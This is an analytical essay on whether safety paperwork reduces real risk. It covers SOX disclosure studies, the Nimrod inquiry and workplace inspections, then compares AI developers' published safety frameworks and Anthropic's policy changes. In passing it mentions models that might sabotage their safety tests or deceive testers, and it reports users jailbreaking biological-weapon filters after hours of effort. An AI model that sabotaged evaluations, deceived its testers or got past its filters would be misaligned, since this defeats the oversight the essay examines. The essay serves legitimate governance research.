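*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) measured how often companies with weak internal controls reported them. The sample consisted of companies that later corrected their published accounts and were known to have had weak controls when they made the errors. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness at the time. The others had declared their controls effective, and the share that reported a weakness fell over the years.

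Companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they were large, needed outside financing or paid their auditor a lot for non-audit services. They were more likely to report them if they had recently changed their managers or auditor, perhaps because newcomers can blame a weakness on their predecessors. Regulators had been wondering why companies were reporting fewer weaknesses, and Rice and Weber's results suggest that the decline did not necessarily mean controls had improved.

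A follow-up study found that companies were worse off for being candid. *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the American Accounting Association's summary of work by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, covers 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had warned investors of a serious weakness beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted to one once they were correcting the accounts anyway. The researchers then looked at what happened to both groups, controlling for factors such as the size of the error and the share-price reaction.

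| Consequence | How much more likely for companies that had given a warning |
|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the financial regulator | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5% to 10% |
| Departure of the chief executive or finance chief | 15% to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6% to 9% |

The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they did not know about it. The disclosure acts like the engineer's memo in the previous section's model, which raises a company's losses because it is candid. Meanwhile, companies that broke the rule by staying silent were no more likely to face penalties.

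Both studies include only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. A company that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and then published accurate accounts is in neither sample. The 32.4% therefore shows how rarely a warning came before a failure, but not how many failures the law prevented. The findings on penalties have a similar limit, since a company that reports a weakness and fixes it in time may not be penalized for reporting it.

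Fear of punishment led banks to report too much and companies to disclose too little, probably because the consequences of a report fall on different people. A bank that reports an innocent customer mostly creates work for investigators, while a company that reports its own weakness gives evidence to people who may later sue it.

### The aircraft that was safe on paper

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the safety case had missed the danger.

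The RAF had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. They took nearly four years and charged more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks were still not properly closed off, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft.

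The hazard came from the original design and from modifications that began in the 1960s, not from the safety case. Crews had also tolerated fuel leaks for decades, and the defence ministry had been through budget cuts and reorganisation. But the safety case was the best chance anyone had to find the problem. Haddon-Cave thought such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

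Fear of blame seems to have played little part in the failings of the Nimrod safety case. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. Haddon-Cave also noticed that consultants often made safety cases long to justify their invoices. Complacency or financial incentives can therefore lead a company to produce empty paperwork even if its staff don't fear blame.

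Haddon-Cave found many of the same faults in other military safety cases. Writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, or set out to prove that the equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might be unsafe. Auditors checked the process more than the substance. At an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, one witness similarly complained that railway audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

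An inquiry into a crash starts with a failure, so it can show how a safety case goes wrong but not how often. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed services write shorter ones, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety.

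Rae and Provan (2019) explain more generally how this happens in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. "Safety work" is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The "safety of work" is whether people avoid injury. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mostly a performance, which may help prevent injuries but also has other purposes.

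They divide safety work into four kinds, which the critical blog post *Smoke screen safety* lists. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, and demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders. Administrative safety work sets rules and follows them. Physical safety work changes the workplace. In an AI company, a speech about responsibility would be social safety work, a published Risk Report would be demonstrated, a sign-off would be administrative, and a filter that blocks dangerous answers would be physical.

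The scheme covers more than Power's distinction. For example, an unrecorded morning safety talk gives a company little protection in court and may not prevent an accident, but it can reassure staff that their employer cares about them. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed safety professionals at work and found that they concentrated on the social, demonstrated and administrative kinds of safety work. They had more difficulty making physical changes, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Many could not say what a given task was meant to achieve. An ethnography can't establish how common this is, and a task may do some good even if the person doing it can't explain why.

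### Inspections that reduced injuries

If safety work were only for show, forcing companies to do more of it would not prevent injuries. The best test of this comes from California, where the state's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

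Random selection matters here because inspectors often visit a workplace after something has gone wrong. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so injuries would often fall after such a visit even if the inspector had done nothing. When inspections are assigned at random, this tendency cannot explain a difference between inspected and uninspected workplaces.

Levine (2012) presented the results to a congressional committee. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries than the others and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or company survival.

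Inspected companies could not easily have produced the 26% fall in costs by hiding injuries instead of preventing them, because the injuries that are easiest to hide are minor and cost little. Costs also fell more than the number of injuries, which suggests that serious injuries declined too. The figures are good evidence that an outside check can lower the primary risk, and they are stronger than any evidence for the opposite view from Takáts or the Nimrod inquiry.

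These studies do not show that every outside check works. Safety inspectors examine machines in the workplace and can legally penalise what they find, whereas the railway auditors at Ladbroke Grove had looked at documents. None of the studies compared the two kinds of check directly, but the contrast fits Rae and Provan's account, since a visit to the factory floor is more likely than a document audit to lead to a physical change.

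### What carries over to AI

Nobody could repeat these studies with AI catastrophes. Frakes and Gruber studied almost 2.5 million hospital stays, and at the average death rate in their data, about 11,500 of those stays were followed by the patient's death within 90 days. Suppose that each AI developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that some procedure halves that chance. If six developers adopted the procedure and six did not, it would take almost 1,700 years for the expected number of catastrophes to reach five in the first group and ten in the second, and even that difference could easily be due to chance.

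Smaller failures, such as jailbreaks that get past a filter, are common enough to count, so a researcher could test whether surprise inspections reduce them, much as Levine and his colleagues did with injuries. It would be difficult to draw conclusions about catastrophes from the results. A saw guard protects a worker's hand but doesn't prevent a factory explosion. Similarly, a developer could become very good at blocking everyday misuse without learning whether its model would sabotage its own safety tests.

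The incentives in these fields apply to AI developers better than the numerical results do. A developer that publishes a Risk Report is reporting on itself, so the accounting studies are probably a closer guide than the banking ones. If admitting a weakness makes it easier to sue a company or dismiss its managers, the company is more likely to under-report than to over-report. Over-reporting is more of a danger for teams that monitor misuse, since they judge other people's conduct, as banks do. A team penalised only for missed attacks would have a reason to flag almost everything, and its reviewers could then overlook a real attack.

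Takáts's result also depends on the bank being unable to report how strongly it suspects a transaction. A capability threshold has the same defect when a company announces only whether a model has crossed it. A company can express degrees of doubt in a Risk Report, but this helps only if readers have time to find them.

The Nimrod case resembles current practice in some ways. Anthropic's August argument about misalignment, with its numbered claims, is much like a safety case. The Nimrod's manufacturers wrote the aircraft's safety case without the people who flew and maintained it, whereas Anthropic's specialists drafted its argument and their colleagues criticised the draft. But in both cases, people were judging their own company's product. Readers of either kind of document can ask how many known hazards were unresolved when somebody signed it.

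The inspection result is the hardest to apply to AI. Factory inspectors usually know what a dangerous machine looks like and how to make it safe, while AI researchers have not agreed on how to fix a model that might deceive its testers. Anthropic's yearly compliance check, which covers procedure but not outcomes, is also closer to the railway audits than to a factory inspection. A reviewer who could attack the safeguards and require the company to repair them would be more like a factory inspector.

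In medicine, researchers could look at death rates to see whether the extra tests run out of fear of blame had helped. AI developers may run tests for the same reason, and some of those tests could be worthwhile, but for the rarest dangers, researchers can't identify the useful ones by counting deaths.

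## What the published frameworks commit companies to

Precise commitments in a published safety framework let outsiders check whether a company did what it promised, and they limit what managers can do when a launch date is close. If the commitments are vague, the company can say it followed its policy almost regardless of what it did.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks with the standards of older high-risk industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. They used 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show it had reached that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides, who advises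 and who checks.

The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion and gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
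|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |

These scores are low, but the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, taken from industries that have had decades to meet it. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten. The researchers also disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third.

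### Procedures and risk levels

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a protocol for deciding whether to develop or release a model. But no company scored above 22% for defining its risk tolerance, the largest risk it is willing to run, and most scored below 10%.

A complete risk tolerance includes both a severity and a probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. xAI gave only a severity, of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. It did not say whether it would accept a one-in-ten chance of such an attack or only a one-in-ten-million chance. OpenAI likewise defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without saying what probability of it would be too high.

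Capability thresholds were nearly as vague. Eight companies scored 10% or less for quantifying them, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help was meaningful. OpenAI was more exact about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is progress equal to a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeeding.

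Anthropic scored 77% for promising to share its test results, and OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since filled part of this gap. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows it to stop reviewers in its formal external reviews from publishing confidential information, but not from publishing criticism.

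The scores for sign-offs varied most. OpenAI got 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results and recommends safeguards, and 90% for the board committee above it. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. But eight companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

Most companies seem to promise procedures more readily than risk levels. Eight of the twelve scored higher on governance than on risk analysis, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Magic scored higher on risk analysis. A company that copied all the best passages from these frameworks would score 75% on governance and only 39% on risk analysis. In the median framework, the two scores are nearly equal because a typical company promises little of either.

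Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow committees and risk officers from banks, but good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. Power's theory points to a less flattering explanation. A company can always prove that it held a meeting, but if it promises to stay below a risk level, a critic may be able to show that it didn't. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and both may be. However, no company described even a process for choosing its risk tolerance. Describing one would require no new science, so the lack of methods can't be the whole explanation.

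Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, found the same gap in earlier versions of five frameworks. None stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or set out a process for estimating probabilities. They also edited the companies' sentences to express uncertainty that the originals left out. For example, they inserted "we assess to" before "pose" in Google DeepMind's description of its approach to models that "pose risks of severe harm", because a test can miss a dangerous ability.

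One objection to publishing a number is that critics would attack it. Collman and his co-authors replied that this was largely the reason to publish one, since others could then find its errors. They also suspected that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would scare off investors, but a framework's wording can't confirm that. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which must assess the remaining risk, partly provide what they wanted, though the policy does not require a number or a ceiling.

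### What OpenAI's text allows

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses affordance analysis to examine what a text lets a particular person do, which a score for detail does not show. An affordance is something that an object makes possible or difficult for someone. For example, a low fence discourages people from entering a field, while a high wall with a locked gate keeps them out.

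The researchers coded passages of OpenAI's framework by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest codes because nobody can get around them. The researchers coded the passages separately for OpenAI's chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, since the same sentence can restrict one of them and free another. They also compared the risks OpenAI tracks with a list of 24 risk categories compiled at MIT.

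Researchers found that OpenAI's safety framework requests systematic testing in only three of the 24 risk categories and demands it in none. They also concluded that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "medium" ability to enable severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains firm wording, such as a rule that a model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release. Coggins and colleagues still found no demands in it, partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and OpenAI could ignore it. That standard would rule out demands in any voluntary policy, so it can't distinguish a firm promise from a loose one.

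"Encourages" also seems too strong. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" labels from its framework, saying they had played no practical part in its work. That leaves the company free to release models at those risk levels, as it did with o1, but gives nobody a new reason to do so.

OpenAI's framework states plainly that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and is responsible for funding work under the framework. This person can reject the group's recommendations or make decisions without it, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster".

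Somebody has to make the final decision, and a chief executive with that power could also use it to impose a delay that the advisers had not asked for. The important safeguard is someone who can stop a chief executive who ignores a good warning. OpenAI's board can do this by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. Coggins and colleagues doubted that the board's committee was independent because, they wrote, the chief executive helped to lead it. But they cited the 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, which can't show who led it when they were writing.

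The two studies reached nearly opposite verdicts on the same arrangement. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI some of its highest scores for having an advisory group and a board committee, while Coggins and colleagues looked at what happens when the chief executive disagrees with those bodies. The second approach is better for judging whether a sign-off can lower the primary risk, because when a decision-maker can bypass an adviser, the adviser's view may be recorded without having much effect on the decision.

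### Who decides, and what must follow

The table compares five companies' frameworks. Anthropic's text dates from July 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. The other entries describe 2025 versions, and Meta has since replaced its version.

| Company | Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold | What must then happen | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, using a draft by the company's specialists | The company carries out its planned safeguards, but must delay a model only in certain competitive situations | The board and the Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks; otherwise they receive the decision afterwards |
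| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence, and the chief executive has the last word | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive can overrule the group, and the board can overrule the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | The company, through bodies it does not name | A review of the safety argument, with measures the company "may include" | Little or nothing about the board |
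| Meta | A team of senior leaders | A stop to development if safeguards fail at the highest level | Little or nothing about the board |
| xAI | Not clearly stated | The company "may" temporarily shut the system down | Little or nothing about the board |

In all five frameworks, the company makes the final decision. OpenAI has the firmest rule, which it had to apply in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls.

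That was narrower than a halt to all development. It complies with the rule as written only if OpenAI had already specified safeguards that would meet its "Critical" standard, and the framework leaves that judgment to OpenAI. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) was still citing the April 2025 version in November, so the update had probably not appeared by then. Even so, the threshold changed what OpenAI's staff could do with the model before its release, which is evidence that it did more than create a record.

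Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing if it could not implement the required safeguards. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the most careless ones in the lead. It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed its threshold for automated research, in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its rivals can make such an argument, it must wait until its protections at least match theirs.

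Neither rule applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations too, but that leaves the choice with the company. Its own staff also decide whether a model is highly capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

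Several other companies judge risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Meta's 2025 threshold covered only models that would "uniquely" enable a disaster, so a second model with the same ability might not count. Stelling and colleagues note the concern that such clauses could let standards fall across the industry, since each company that lowers its own makes it easier for the rest to follow. A fixed standard, however, can penalise the company that keeps to it.

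Some companies have also loosened their wording without explaining why. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold partly by a doubling of the rate of progress seen between 2020 and 2024. In version 3.0 it compares progress only with "historical rates", and it no longer names the three councils that oversaw its decisions. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but by August 2025 it said only that it might. It also removed specific thresholds that had appeared in its draft. The month before it published the final version, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cybersecurity tests. The timing is suspicious, but xAI may have had a good reason, such as finding that the thresholds measured the wrong thing, and outsiders can't tell without an explanation.

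### Whether developers should set their own thresholds

Singhal, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, objects to developers writing their own frameworks, because each developer then chooses which risks to cover, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Under the international standard on safety, whether a risk is tolerable depends on the values of society, so a developer that writes its own framework is making society's judgment about its own conduct. Singhal concludes that the frameworks provide security, meaning that they keep a model within limits its developer set, but do not establish that anyone is safe. Singhal leaves open whether they lower the risk in practice.

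Developers have this freedom at every stage. OpenAI chose its risk categories using its own five criteria, and in 2025 it dropped persuasion for not meeting them. "Harmful manipulation" does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to satisfy statutes. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI has not committed itself to much on safeguards, because it does not say how sure it must be that they work.

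Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that companies have freedom in defining their thresholds. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. The tools would then have doubled the pace, but Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count this as crossing the threshold. It explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might well just continue. This argument is reasonable, but a company that wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold could also make it.

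The main reply to Singhal is that nobody else yet has the knowledge to do this work. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing documents like its Risk Reports. It also says that nobody can specify in detail, this far ahead, which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. Its own history supports this. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the ability, at the level it had described, did not require those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. An outside body could have made the same mistake and taken longer to correct it, although a critic might say that Anthropic had simply relaxed a restriction on itself.

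Developers' knowledge is a good reason for them to run the tests and propose the thresholds, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone else should bear. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a dam is to fail, but the people living below it have as much right to say what chance of failure is acceptable. Anthropic accepts part of this, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate. Companies could also ask outsiders about risk tolerance now, without giving them access to a model, but almost all of the twelve companies scored zero for doing so.

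### What the wording leaves out

What companies write in their frameworks may differ from what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share its test results. A company can also be more careful than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies with strong frameworks and poor practices, and underrate companies with weak frameworks and good practices. Under their criteria, a company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one so high that a dangerous model would stay below it.

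A company may be unable to keep a precise promise. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to have enough safety margin to give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A reader who scored only the text would have rated the old policy, with its exact number, above the new one, in which Anthropic admits that the science was not ready.

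Different graders also reach different results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The two projects measured different things, so both could be right, but an investor who saw only one could get a misleading impression of Meta.

The wording of a framework is weak evidence of a company's motives. A company may leave out a number because nobody knows it, or because a court could later hold the company to it. A company worried about secondary risk therefore has reason to promise many procedures and few risk levels, but an honest company that did not know how to measure AI risk might write the same document.

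A published ranking can itself encourage paperwork. Amazon earned the highest score for protecting its models from theft, 74%, with nearly three pages that even name its encryption standards. In principle, a company could score 54% by copying its competitors' best passages, without training more testers or fixing any filters. Companies outside the leading five developers already hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they face less pressure to keep their promises.

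A ranking can also do some good, because employees can ask why their company isn't keeping a promise it made in public. Graders could discourage empty promises by giving full marks only when a company can cite a case where the promised procedure changed a decision. They would then need evidence from people who were present when the decision was made.

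## What people who run the procedures say about them

Holden Karnofsky was present for many of Anthropic's decisions. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and pitch it to AI companies. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted one, joined the staff full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite that became version 3.0. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the day Anthropic released that version, describes at length what the old policy had done inside the company.

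Testimony can show what a published framework can't, such as which departments had to yield or what people worried about in meetings. But a witness sees only part of a company and usually has something to gain. Karnofsky was defending a policy he had designed. A commenter also pointed out that he stood to become very rich through his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, once the company went public. He wrote that his views were his own, and some of what he reported is unflattering to the company.

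### Getting departments to cooperate

Karnofsky had hoped that these policies would act as forcing functions. Once a company had publicly called certain safeguards necessary, it would try hard to have them ready because falling short would be embarrassing. Embarrassment is a secondary risk, so he was counting on companies' fear for their reputations to lower the primary risk. In Power's account, that fear mostly draws effort away from the primary risk.

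His best example is Anthropic's effort to stop jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. After researchers built a filter for dangerous exchanges, engineers had to fit it into the systems that serve customers, keep it fast and cheap to run, and update it whenever those systems changed. Somebody had to answer customers whose harmless questions it blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Other companies that sell access to Anthropic's models had to run the same filters. The people responsible had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous.

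Anthropic's policy gave its teams a common goal that the company's leaders had publicly endorsed. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments, and Karnofsky advised teams on what the goal required. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something much like the policy. He was unsure whether the result justified the effort, and conceded that the researchers who built the filters might have found a better use for their time.

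Some readers doubted that the filters had achieved much. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, estimated in a comment on Karnofsky's account that anyone could jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of work. Another commenter replied that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which was outside the filters' scope. One of the people responsible for that example said they had later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work. They added that the vulnerability had since been fixed.

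Karnofsky was less satisfied with the policy's effect on security. Anthropic concentrated on preventing theft of its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, particularly by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. He thought the limits were a reasonable bet but worried that the company had neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

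Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to be able to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't require this, and Karnofsky believed the company would probably have met that easier version without the new limits.

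Anthropic's change log records that in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. It argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded one. The argument is plausible, but the amendment also meant that Anthropic no longer had to build the hardest defence.

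### A report that changed later decisions

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky helped write a safeguards report to explain to the company's board and the public why it believed it had met the standard. The writers had to collect information from many parts of the company, and seeing it in one place gave them a much better idea of where the biggest weaknesses were and which safeguards mattered most to the argument.

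The report kept influencing decisions after they had finished it. When colleagues wanted to change how a filter worked or exempt a customer from it, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged changes that would increase the risk but still allowed them.

An employee who dreads writing an awkward disclosure is partly worried about blame, but that worry can stop them from removing a filter. This works only if the company discloses its changes and somebody reads the disclosures. The same dread could also discourage a change that would make the model safer but is hard to explain to outsiders.

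People making decisions about the filters at Anthropic knew about the report and brought it up, whereas almost nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod had heard of its safety case. Karnofsky is the only source for this, and he took part in the work he describes. But he says specifically how the report helped, and his colleagues could contradict him, so his account is more credible than a general statement that the report was valuable.

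### Pressure to find that a model was safe

The old policy's higher thresholds covered models that could help states develop weapons or that could dramatically speed up AI research. People generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect such models from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have a similar effect.

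The urgency behind the ASL-3 work disappeared. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements, and hope that they would not have to meet the standard soon. If they found that a model had crossed one of the thresholds, the policy would require a pause, which Karnofsky expected to badly damage the company with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

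His evidence about the pressure is fairly strong, since he was there and the admission embarrasses his employer. But the admission also supports his case for dropping the rule, so it isn't entirely against his interest. His assurance that the pressure did no harm is weaker, because people under pressure are poor judges of whether it has swayed them, and he would have faced serious consequences for saying that it had.

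The public record partly supports him. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky reported that nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it did not want to rely on that judgment alone. Both decisions were cautious, but neither threshold would have forced a long pause, so they do not show what the company would do if much more were at stake.

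Karnofsky also thought that strict rules could take safety staff away from more important work, because those staff often handle much of the compliance. If they find the rules unreasonable, they may follow the wording and ignore the purpose. Anthropic had similarly reported in 2024 that testing models every three months had led teams to run frequent tests instead of more thorough ones.

### What version 3.0 changed

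Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Karnofsky thought Anthropic had been using one set of rules for three purposes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates those purposes.

| Job | Before | From version 3.0 |
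|---|---|---|
| Saying what would keep the risk low | Anthropic's own commitments, with required safeguards for each threshold | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic promotes but does not promise to follow alone |
| Assessing the danger | Reports on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards met the standard | Risk Reports that state the overall risk, whatever it is |
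| Getting safety work done | An implied pause if the safeguards were not ready | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are not binding |

The old commitment always had an exception, which GovAI traced through the earlier versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

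Even so, GovAI saw a real change in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors lagged behind, but now it starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved the standard for resisting theft by states from its commitments to its recommendations.

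Anthropic intends the Roadmap's goals to be "ambitious but achievable" and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. While drafting the goals, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would have to do the work and whether those people thought it was possible. He compared the goals to a runner's personal best, and thought he would run faster chasing that than chasing a world record. The penalty for missing a goal is that the company is embarrassed, its leaders are annoyed, and performance reviews reflect it.

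By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how long it should keep data. Neither result is strong evidence of safety, since a company can launch a project that later fails. A harder goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to develop an internal method that would find jailbreaks as well as all the outsiders it pays to find ways around its filters combined. In February it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, but it reported that it had done so on 6 October. Anthropic was judging its own work, and it might have built the system without a public goal. Still, the result shows that a company may finish difficult safety work without the threat of a self-imposed pause.

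Fear of blame also seems to have influenced Anthropic's new rules on external review, which require it only for heavily redacted reports on extremely capable models. Karnofsky said with unusual openness that a reviewer would see sensitive information and could then criticise the company in public. If the criticism was unreasonable, Anthropic would have "relatively little recourse". He also gave other reasons, including a shortage of qualified reviewers without close ties to the company. Anthropic had already begun a voluntary review of its first Risk Report.

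### The dispute over the pause

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Habryka wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He had long predicted that Anthropic would be unable to protect its models from states and would rewrite the rule before it had to comply. He said that employees had dismissed this and that some had told him to defer to the company's security chief.

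Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier remarks Habryka had quoted, replied that he had been explaining the policy as it stood, not promising that it would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy, as the policy allows, and shares them.

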